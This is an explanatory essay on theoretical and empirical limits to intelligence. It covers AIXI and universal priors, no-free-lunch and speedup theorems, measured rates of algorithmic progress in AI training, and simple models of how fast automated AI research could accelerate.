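The length of a program depends on the programming language, so K, Υ and AIXI all need a reference machine, a universal computer whose language sets the lengths. The choice of machine makes only a limited difference to Solomonoff induction, because any universal computer can translate another's programs. Switching machines changes K(μ) by at most the length of the translator. A 10,000-bit translator adds at most about 3,466 to the bound on total squared error.

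*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such protection. In one example, an agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and a policy gets only every third bit right. The paper constructs a reference machine that gives AIXI a prior under which the environment will probably behave normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but will never give another reward once the agent departs from it.

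If AIXI gives the threat a probability of 91%, departing from the policy can earn at most 0.09 out of a maximum of 1. Obeying earns about 0.33, so AIXI obeys. While it obeys, the threatening environment and the normal one produce the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against the threat. It keeps predicting a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the next bit regardless of what it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if it wrongly expects an action to be harmful, it may never try that action and discover the mistake.

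The same construction undermines Υ as a measure. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. Any version of AIXI scores close to zero under some other machine, while a different agent scores close to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a version of AIXI, with limits on computing time and program length, that never acts.

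Leike and Hutter also rule out a weaker standard, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any choice a policy makes, some environment rewards that choice and punishes the alternative.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these reference machines unnatural. The results do not show that AIXI would behave foolishly on a machine a programmer might actually choose. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine does not help either, because someone still has to choose the standard.

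More exploration would fix part of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent whose average reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. To achieve this, it has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This standard is a poor definition of a perfect reasoner, since an agent can also meet it by walking into a trap, where no action makes a difference and so every action is optimal.

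Some critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a basis for the measure. With different weights, a different agent could have the highest score.

### Equal weights and endless speedups

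One way to avoid choosing weights would be to count every problem equally. David Wolpert and William Macready examined this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) for methods that look for the highest value of an unknown function by testing points one at a time, without repeating any. They showed that, averaged over all possible functions, every method does equally well after the same number of tests. This is a version of the theorem Towell relies on, applied to search.

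An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight arrangements. A player who opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever boxes they choose, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others. But if there are always exactly two prizes, in neighbouring boxes, a player who starts with the middle box always finds a prize on the first try, while one who starts with the left box does so in only one of the two possible arrangements.

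Weighting all problems equally leaves no room for improvement, which is a good reason not to measure intelligence that way. As in Towell's argument, problems without a pattern dominate the average. For 100-bit inputs with yes-or-no outputs, writing down a typical function takes about 2^100 ≈ 10^30 bits, more than all the computers on Earth can store. Υ gives such functions very little weight, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

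Some tasks also have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967). For example, one yes-or-no task has an exponentially faster program for every program that solves it. Where the first program takes a million steps, the faster one takes at most 19, except on a finite number of inputs. The faster program can itself be improved on by the same degree, and so on without end. This is possible because the set of excepted inputs can grow along the way, so a later program may be faster only on much longer inputs.

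Blum's speedup theorem shows that some tasks have no best method, and so no ceiling on speed. For any program that solves such a task, another program is faster on all but a finite number of inputs. But Blum constructed these tasks for the proof, and people do not need to solve them. The exceptions could also include every input that anyone will ever use. No general procedure can turn a program into the faster one, so the theorem does not give an AI a way to improve itself forever.

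### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so one alternative is a simple program that predicts almost as well. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that such programs have limits even with unlimited data and computing time. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence. A program can generate that sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and printing the opposite of its guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits itself.

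This also means that no computable predictor is the best one. Each has a sequence it always gets wrong. A better predictor can start by assuming that the data are that sequence, then switch to the old predictor's method as soon as the data differ from it. The new predictor eventually learns everything the old one did, plus that sequence. But it also has a sequence it always gets wrong, so it can be improved in the same way, and the process never ends.

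Legg's second result is that, beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that a predictor is this powerful. Suppose such proofs existed for every n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one about a predictor that learns every sequence of up to n bits, and print that predictor. This program would be a short description of the predictor, which the first result rules out when n is large. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, proof becomes impossible at around n = 1,000. He concludes that researchers will eventually have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

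These results are less restrictive in practice than they sound. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, while the parameters of a large language model take up many billions of bytes, so the need for a complex program is hardly an obstacle to building one. The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits can be produced by some program in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. That includes any sequence a feasible computation could keep producing, although the predictor itself would be far too slow to use.

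### The best program for a given machine

All the results so far allow unlimited memory or time, which no real computer has. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms, so there must be a limit to how intelligent an AI on that hardware could be.

A machine with S bits of memory can hold at most 2^S different programs. On any agreed test, at least one of them gets the highest score. Blum's endless series of faster programs is impossible here because the machine has room for only finitely many programs and inputs.

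The argument is valid but gives no useful figure. There are 2^400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^120 possible programs of 50 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. Even one operation per program would exceed that estimate, and a real search would have to test every program on many tasks. Some programs would never produce an answer, and confirming that one is stuck in a loop can take up to 2^S steps.

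In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Leonid Levin described a better way to search when correct answers are easy to check. His method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits about 2^−l of the computing time. If that program finds the answer in t steps, the search finds it in about 2^l × t steps. For a program of only 100 bits, the search takes about 10^30 times as long as the program alone. The method cannot identify the most intelligent program, because there is no quick way to check that no other program is better.

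Engineers train a neural network by making many small changes that improve its score, so they find good programs without examining most of the alternatives. But the result could be far from the best. To know how far, they would need a proven limit on how good a program could be. Researchers calculated a comparable limit for the tour of the world's cities by relaxing the rules, but nobody has one for general intelligence.

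A program can exist without anyone being able to write it. Leike and Hutter prove that computable programs can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. When later rewards count for less and less, a program only needs a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps, and after that it can do anything. But filling in the table would require knowing what AIXI would do, and no computer can run AIXI.

Eth and Davidson expect the limit to be far above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers, partly because people still gain from larger populations, specialisation and culture, with no apparent end. This is fair evidence that humanity can still improve, but it doesn't establish by how much, and neither does the fact that the number of programs is finite.

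### Hutter on whether intelligence is bounded

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter first imagines a world where the only activity is noughts and crosses. Players there can learn an optimal strategy, after which nobody can play more intelligently, however fast computers become. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but finding it takes so much computation that players in a chess world could keep improving without reaching it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

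Chess also illustrates Chalmers's point that whether intelligence explodes can depend on the scale. Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence I = 1. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1−I), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score grows without limit as a program approaches perfection, even though its moves are the same on both scales. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, since a program at 0.999 is hardly different from a perfect one.

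He applies the same reasoning to the real world, where AIXI's score is the upper bound on Υ. Machines could approach it without reaching it, and the remaining gains might be tiny. But he also considers that a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which agents survive or gain power. He compares this to races won by a fraction of a second, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

The important question for him is where people are on this scale. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, so he finds it plausible that something could be much more intelligent than humans. But he also notes that behaviour once considered irrational often makes sense once the person's goals are clear, so people may already be almost optimal at achieving their goals. He doubts this but cannot rule it out. The series from worms to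 humans suggests that the scale continues upwards, but it cannot show how far.

If people were close to the bound, machines beyond it would differ from one another only in speed and in the information they had. People could then understand what the machines did by recording it and playing it back slowly. If people were far below the bound, they would not understand the recording at any speed.

Even a known upper bound would not show where AI progress will stop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises the assumption that self-improvement would end only at the limits of intelligence. Self-improvement could level off well below those limits, and different intelligence explosions might end at different levels.

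### Three meanings of "unknown"

Some of the missing numbers could be measured but have not been yet. Nobody knows how people would score on a sample of the environments that Legg and Hutter describe, but psychologists could choose a hundred of them and test volunteers. Solving chess endings with more than seven pieces would take a great deal of storage and computing time, but no new mathematics.

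Other numbers exist but are not computable. Once the reference machine is fixed, AIXI's score has an exact value, but no program can calculate it to whatever accuracy is requested and confirm that it has done so. More computers and cleverer engineers will not change this. By contrast, a finite calculation would find the best program for a particular data centre, but nobody could ever complete that calculation.

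The ceiling also depends on how intelligence is defined. If every problem counts equally, people are already at the ceiling. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, their distance from it depends on the reference machine. No experiment can show which weights are correct. People can choose weights to suit their purposes, for example by counting only tasks that matter to them, but Genewein and colleagues note that strictly restricting the tasks in this way would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI an ideal.

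On a single task with an agreed score, the definition is settled and evidence can accumulate. Most of it comes from better machines, each of which raises the highest score known to be possible. Showing that the ceiling is close requires a proof that covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented. It is therefore harder to prove that people are already near the optimum, as Chollet claims, than to prove that they are not. A long series of failed attempts to build something better would be only weak evidence for his claim.

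## How much algorithms have improved and how much room is left

For many textbook problems, computer scientists have proved a limit that no algorithm can beat, so they can compare the best known algorithm with that limit. Nobody has proved such a limit for the methods that train AI systems, so estimates of how much those methods could improve rely on past progress and on comparisons with the brain.

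### Problems with a proven limit

The counting argument from the first section shows that sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case. At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or more, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2). It is also at most n^n. Taking logarithms gives

(n/2) × log2(n/2) ≤ log2(n!) ≤ n × log2(n),

so the minimum grows in proportion to n log n.

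Merge sort achieves this rate. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly comparing their first items. Each round of merging takes at most n comparisons, and there are about log2(n) rounds. For a million items, the theoretical minimum is 18.49 million comparisons and merge sort never needs more than 18.95 million, so no other comparison method could improve on that worst case by more than 2.5%.

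*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examines whether other problems have a similar history. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to collect 113 families of algorithms, each containing every algorithm for the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input.

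Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the first method took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. Large gains are possible even without such a jump. An example is the problem of finding the stretch of a list whose numbers have the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 Joseph Kadane had one that took about n. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, the first method would take about 30 years to process a list of a million numbers, and Kadane's would take a thousandth of a second.

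The gain from a better algorithm depends strongly on the size of the problem. Replacing an n² method with an n log n method cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand, and about 33 million when n is a billion. Sherry and Thompson found that the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The share of families that improved faster than computer hardware was 18%, 30% and 43% at those three sizes.

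About a third of the known algorithm families improved in the 1970s, but only 7% did in the 2010s. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) checked whether this was because little room for improvement remained, by comparing the best algorithm in each of the 113 families with the best proven limit. In 64% of families, the algorithm already matched the limit apart from a constant factor. In another 15%, the gap grew more slowly than the input size, n. Only four families still had room for an exponential improvement.

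Some of these limits depend on unproven conjectures. One of Liu's examples is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another (three for "kitten" and "sitting"). By 1968 researchers had a method that takes about n² steps for strings of length n. In 2015 two teams showed that no method could be much faster, assuming a widely believed conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. Until then, researchers could not tell whether a much faster method was impossible or they had just not found it.

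On most of these problems, then, a superintelligence could beat humanity's best algorithms by at most a constant factor, but this limit applies only to exact answers in the worst case. Liu left out approximate methods, as did Sherry and Thompson, who also treated a change from one exponential method to another as no effective improvement. That rule would exclude the travelling-salesman method that cut the time for 20 cities from two years to under a second.

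Practical gains on hard problems have been large. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest between old and new programs for finding values that make a logical formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many formulas as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Two decades of better software therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware, although the time needed in the worst case is still believed to grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

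### Matrix multiplication, where the limit is still unknown

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. The method taught in schools uses n³ multiplications of single numbers to multiply two n × n matrices. The answer contains n² numbers, so any method needs at least about n² steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest exponent for which large matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω steps, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. It is therefore between 2 and 3, but nobody knows its exact value.

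Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can split each large matrix into four blocks, do seven block multiplications, and use the same method for each of those. Doubling n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which gives ω ≤ log2(7) ≈ 2.81. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be halved ten times, and (7/8)^10 ≈ 0.26, so the method saves about three quarters of the multiplications.

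By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the bound to 2.376, and it has hardly moved since. The record was 2.371339 in 2025, and Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reduced it to 2.371177. They treat the search for a better bound as an optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves some upper bound on ω. Techniques from machine learning let them solve a version with 7 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 25,000 for the previous record. They then improved their optimisation program using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of the total gain.

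For matrices with a million rows, the new bound would reduce the number of steps by about 0.2% if the constant factors stayed the same. If ω were 2, the number of steps would fall by a factor of about 170. Both figures are theoretical, because the constants in algorithms of this kind are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented one.

Thirty-six years of tiny gains are only weak evidence that the true exponent, ω, is near 2.37. Every improvement in the past 40 years has relied on one technique, the laser method. Josh Alman proved that a much broader class of methods, which includes this one, cannot reach ω = 2 from the mathematical object that Coppersmith and Winograd started with. Progress would therefore have levelled off somewhere above 2 even if ω is exactly 2.

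In 2025, AlphaEvolve produced its best-known result in this field, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve also matched the best known result in 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and beat it in 14. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers.

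Applied repeatedly, the new method lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792, which is still far above the record for ω but might be usable. The obstacle is again the constant factor. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the operation count to about 7.375 × n^2.792, including additions, while Winograd's version of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.807. The two counts are equal when n^0.0149 = 7.375/6, at about a million rows, and below that size Winograd's version needs fewer operations. A machine beat a record that people had failed to improve for half a century, but the gain is too small to matter for most matrices people multiply.

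### Measuring progress in AI training

Language models have no proven performance limit or exact answer to measure progress against, so researchers compare training methods by how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 300 units of computation and the new one needs 100, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

Ho and colleagues estimated this gain from published results for about 230 language models. They started from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments:

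L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represent better algorithms by letting the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the date, even when the real values stay the same.

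Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. For example, if better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 1/(1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

Ho and colleagues also found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 down to 1.8 a year. At the central estimate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 was a factor of 22,000. Physical computation grew by a factor of about a million in the same period, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

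The 22,000-fold gain is an estimate made by multiplying smaller gains over many years. Nobody has observed it directly, because almost nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough computation to allow the comparison. Better algorithms also tended to arrive together with larger budgets, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold. Over nine years, that would lower the annual gain only from about 3.0-fold to 2.4-fold, because small differences in annual growth compound into a large difference in the total.

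Estimates also differ because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They excluded later training and methods that let a model reason at length before it answers. One estimate is that the move to reasoning models was worth about 10 times more pre-training compute, although these models cost much more to run. Progress is therefore faster when measured by mathematics or programming tests than by loss on Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues also could not distinguish better algorithms from better data, so their estimate includes both.

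Extending the frontier is also different from catching up with it. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to train the first model that reaches some test score, and a year later another company reaches the same score with 5 × 10^23. The compute needed for that score has fallen twentyfold. But the second company may have trained its model on the first model's answers, which makes it much easier to match a known result but may be little help in surpassing it. The rate of improvement measured from such followers can be far higher than the rate at which the leading company's own methods improve, so it would be a mistake to use it to forecast the frontier.

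### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

Most innovations cut the computation needed by less than half, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over the older design, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, far below 22,000.

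Comparing two designs at different scales revealed much of the missing gain. Before 2017, the leading networks for language were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can refer directly to any earlier token within its range. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these results gives a ratio of 77 for training runs typical of 2017 and 352 for those typical of 2023.

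A gap like this widens as computation grows, even without new inventions. If a method's advantage grows by half with every tenfold increase in computation, a millionfold increase makes the advantage 1.5^6 ≈ 11 times larger.

The second gain of this kind came from dividing computation differently between the size of a model and its data. In 2020 an OpenAI team advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate. The correction is worth little in small runs but about 3.7 times at the scale of 2023. The remaining innovations add about 2.6 times at any scale. Multiplying the three gives

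352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

which Gundlach and colleagues report as 3,360 before rounding, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of it. The rest of the gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data or from innovations that they did not test.

The extrapolation is the weakest point, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while leading models in 2023 had many billions. The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM, a design that few people still try to improve. A better-tuned LSTM might scale more like a transformer, which would remove much of the extrapolated gap of 352. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since the gap widened from 7.9 to 29 within the tested range.

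A rate of algorithmic progress also means little without a stated baseline, because the same models can show different rates against different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

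Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates how much slower progress would have been with a fixed amount of computation, using figures that differ somewhat from those in the paper's current text. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as computation grew, but it would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the gain at that fixed scale would have come from the switch to transformers. The note adds that progress may depend even more strongly on computation, because other researchers have found gains of 7 and 20 times from mixtures of experts, and those gains also grow with scale.

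This could make future progress on fixed hardware slower or faster than past rates suggest. It could be slower because much of the past progress needed growing budgets. But larger budgets may also make new algorithms worth using that nobody has had a reason to try, so a developer whose budget stopped growing at a very high level could still have many methods left to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the pessimistic case with a simple model. The usual assumption is that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. The alternative is

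C = min(A, T) × T,

in which algorithms better than the available computation can exploit bring no benefit. With T = 5, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves C at 25. With T = 1,000, the same improvement raises C from 10,000 to a million. If this model is right, even a perfect algorithm would soon leave a developer waiting for more computers.

The same paper also considers a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large computing budgets because budgets were growing and they needed such algorithms. If computation had stayed fixed, they might have looked for and found different improvements. An older post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, made the related proposal that good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful, but researchers need better hardware to explore them. Neither explanation can be tested with the historical record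 of AI alone, because computation never stopped growing.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left in AI software

Past rates of improvement cannot show how much room is left. Forethought tried to estimate this in the same rough research note as the computer chip limit discussed earlier, and concluded that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or ten trillion times. Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions.

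The calculation starts with the same 10^24 operations for a human lifetime of learning. It then assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations, by supposing that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If such a model made about as good use of each operation as a person does once trained, it would have needed

10^29 / 10^24 = 10^5

times as much computation to learn. Training could therefore become at least 5 OOMs more efficient. The note adds another 4 to 12 OOMs for learning better than the brain does, which makes 9 to 17 in total, with a midpoint of 13.

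All of these numbers are estimates. Serious estimates of the brain's speed range from at least 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so the 10^24 could be a hundred times too high or too low. The 10^29 is a projection from February 2025, not the amount OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The first gap also depends on the assumption that a model trained with 10^29 operations would match a person. If 10^27 operations were enough, the gap would shrink from 5 OOMs to 3, and if 10^29 were not enough, it would be larger than 5.

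A solid argument supports the first step. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the brain's efficiency with data and energy as proof that a system can be that efficient. It argues that a data shortage would therefore delay AI companies only until they invented more efficient methods. Inventing them could still take a long time, because knowing that a brain can do something does not tell engineers how to do it. They may also need a substitute for the learning biases that evolution gave children.

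The second step, from 4 to 12 OOMs beyond the brain, is a reasoned guess. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and a machine could learn from better material. Forethought also mentions that people can share what they know only through language, and repeats the earlier points about biological constraints, human variation and blind evolution. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they give no way to choose between a factor of 10 and a factor of 10^12.

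Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain is close to the best possible efficiency for its hardware, also doubts that software has much room to improve. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he claims that human programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the software behind several early 3D games, quickly found the best that each generation of hardware could do. A reader objected in the LessWrong comments that Einstein produced far more science than an average person without using any more computation.

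The contest between old and new programs is evidence against Cannell's claim. If the programmers of the early 2000s had found the best software for their machines, programs from 2019 could not have done so much better on even older computers. The evidence from neural networks fits his claim better, at least at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of research may have improved algorithms only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved in the same period.

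Changing the assumptions changes the total a great deal:

| Assumptions | OOMs up to the brain's efficiency | OOMs beyond the brain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's | 5 | 4–12 | 9–17 |
| At most 10 OOMs beyond the brain | 5 | 4–10 | 9–15 |
| A lifetime of learning takes only 10^22 operations | 7 | 4–12 | 11–19 |
| The brain is close to optimal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, but a lifetime takes 10^26 operations | 3 | 0 | 3 |
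| The same, and 10^27 operations of training already match a person | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row has a midpoint of 12, so a small change to the top of the guessed range is enough to remove a factor of ten. The last row leaves room for only a tenfold improvement. Other gains, such as running a trained model with less compute, could add to any of these totals.

At the rate Ho and colleagues found, algorithmic progress would use up 5 OOMs of room in about 11 years and 13 OOMs in about 29, if the rate stayed the same and AI did not speed up the research. At Forethought's rate for fixed computation, a doubling every 13 months, the same gains would take about 18 and 47 years. But if gains depend on scale, a single total may be misleading, because an algorithm that saves 13 OOMs in a run of 10^29 operations might save far less in a run of 10^24.

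An OOM more effective compute also doesn't produce an OOM more ability. In the transformer experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove scaled as C^−0.093, where C is the compute used. At that rate, one OOM removes 19% of that loss, 5 OOMs remove 66%, and 13 OOMs remove 94%. Nobody has checked the formula over anything close to 13 OOMs, and nobody knows how much better at science a model becomes when that loss falls by another tenth.

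If the brain is close to optimal, training methods could never do much better, but a machine could still learn much more than a person. A developer who matched the brain's efficiency and still used 10^29 operations could give a single system 100,000 human lifetimes of learning. About 8 billion people are learning at once, but most of them learn the same things, and each can draw directly on only one lifetime of experience. The system would also need 100,000 lifetimes' worth of things to learn, and once it had learned what people already know, it would have to get the rest from new experiments and experience.

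## What a limit would imply for the pace and extent of AI progress

A limit determines where progress has to stop, but not how quickly AI gets there. AI could take decades to approach a limit just above the human level, or only a few years to get most of the way to a much higher one. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both the limit and the speed of progress below it.

### Three possible heights

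If the best possible performance on most tasks is only slightly better than humanity's, AI's results on those tasks would level off at or below that small margin, however long progress continues. AI could still become faster and cheaper, because a limit on quality does not limit speed. An AI that designed bridges slightly better than the best teams of engineers, but finished in an afternoon, would transform the construction industry. An AI with similar advantages on nearly every task might even count as superintelligent by Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires an AI to outperform large groups of experts in less time but does not require a large margin.

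A limit moderately above humanity would let AI clearly outperform us, for example by designing drugs that succeed in trials twice as often. Progress might then last for years rather than decades. Rivals could also catch up with the leading developer once it reached the limit.

A limit far above humanity would not restrict AI's lead in practice for a long time. Until then, the size of that lead would depend on how fast AI had improved and which other obstacles it had met. The limit can also vary by task, from noughts and crosses, where people can already play perfectly, to perhaps drug design, where it may be far above human ability.

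In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord lists obstacles that could stop AI progress before it reaches any ultimate limit. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program of any kind, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. A lack of training data could stop progress even earlier. So if AI levelled off near the human level, that would be weak evidence of a limit there, because a new design might restart progress.

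Forecasts often express the distance to a limit in OOMs of effective compute. If better software multiplies effective compute by 3 each year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for language models, the time needed to gain D OOMs is

D / log10(3) ≈ D / 0.48 years.

Twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs), close to Forethought's central estimate of the room left, would take about 25 years, and 2 OOMs would take about 4. At ten times that pace, 12 OOMs would take about 2.5 years and 2 OOMs about 5 months. These figures assume a constant pace, but AI may speed up the research, and a nearby limit would slow it down. Even without any acceleration, AI could far exceed humanity if the limit is high and progress continues for long enough.

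### How research could speed itself up

Once AI systems do all the research that improves AI software, each improvement also increases the number of researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas early, so each further improvement takes more work. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger.

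Cumulative research effort is all the work done so far. By definition, each time it doubles, software efficiency doubles r times and the automated workforce becomes 2^r times as large. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work as the previous doubling, so the time required changes by a factor of

2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r).

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. If the first doubling of research effort takes a year and r is 1.5, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. With r = 1, every doubling takes a year. With r = 0.5, the second takes 17 months and the third takes two years.

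Progress can slow without ever stopping. With r = 0.5, for example, software efficiency in this model rises by the same amount every year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. Even if the limit is extremely high, AI may therefore approach it very slowly.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates after full automation. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Another study estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess.

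To project the speed of the acceleration, Chan and colleagues use a model from the economics of innovation. After full automation, the growth rate of software efficiency A is

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. λ measures how much more researchers speed up the work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, λ/β, is r. Averaging over the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long.

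For the pace to increase tenfold, efficiency has to double log2(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as one recent estimate of progress in training efficiency implies, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

AI would then make as much progress in about five weeks as it makes in a year at today's pace. If the doubling time started at the eight months that Ho and colleagues found, the same acceleration would take about two and a half years.

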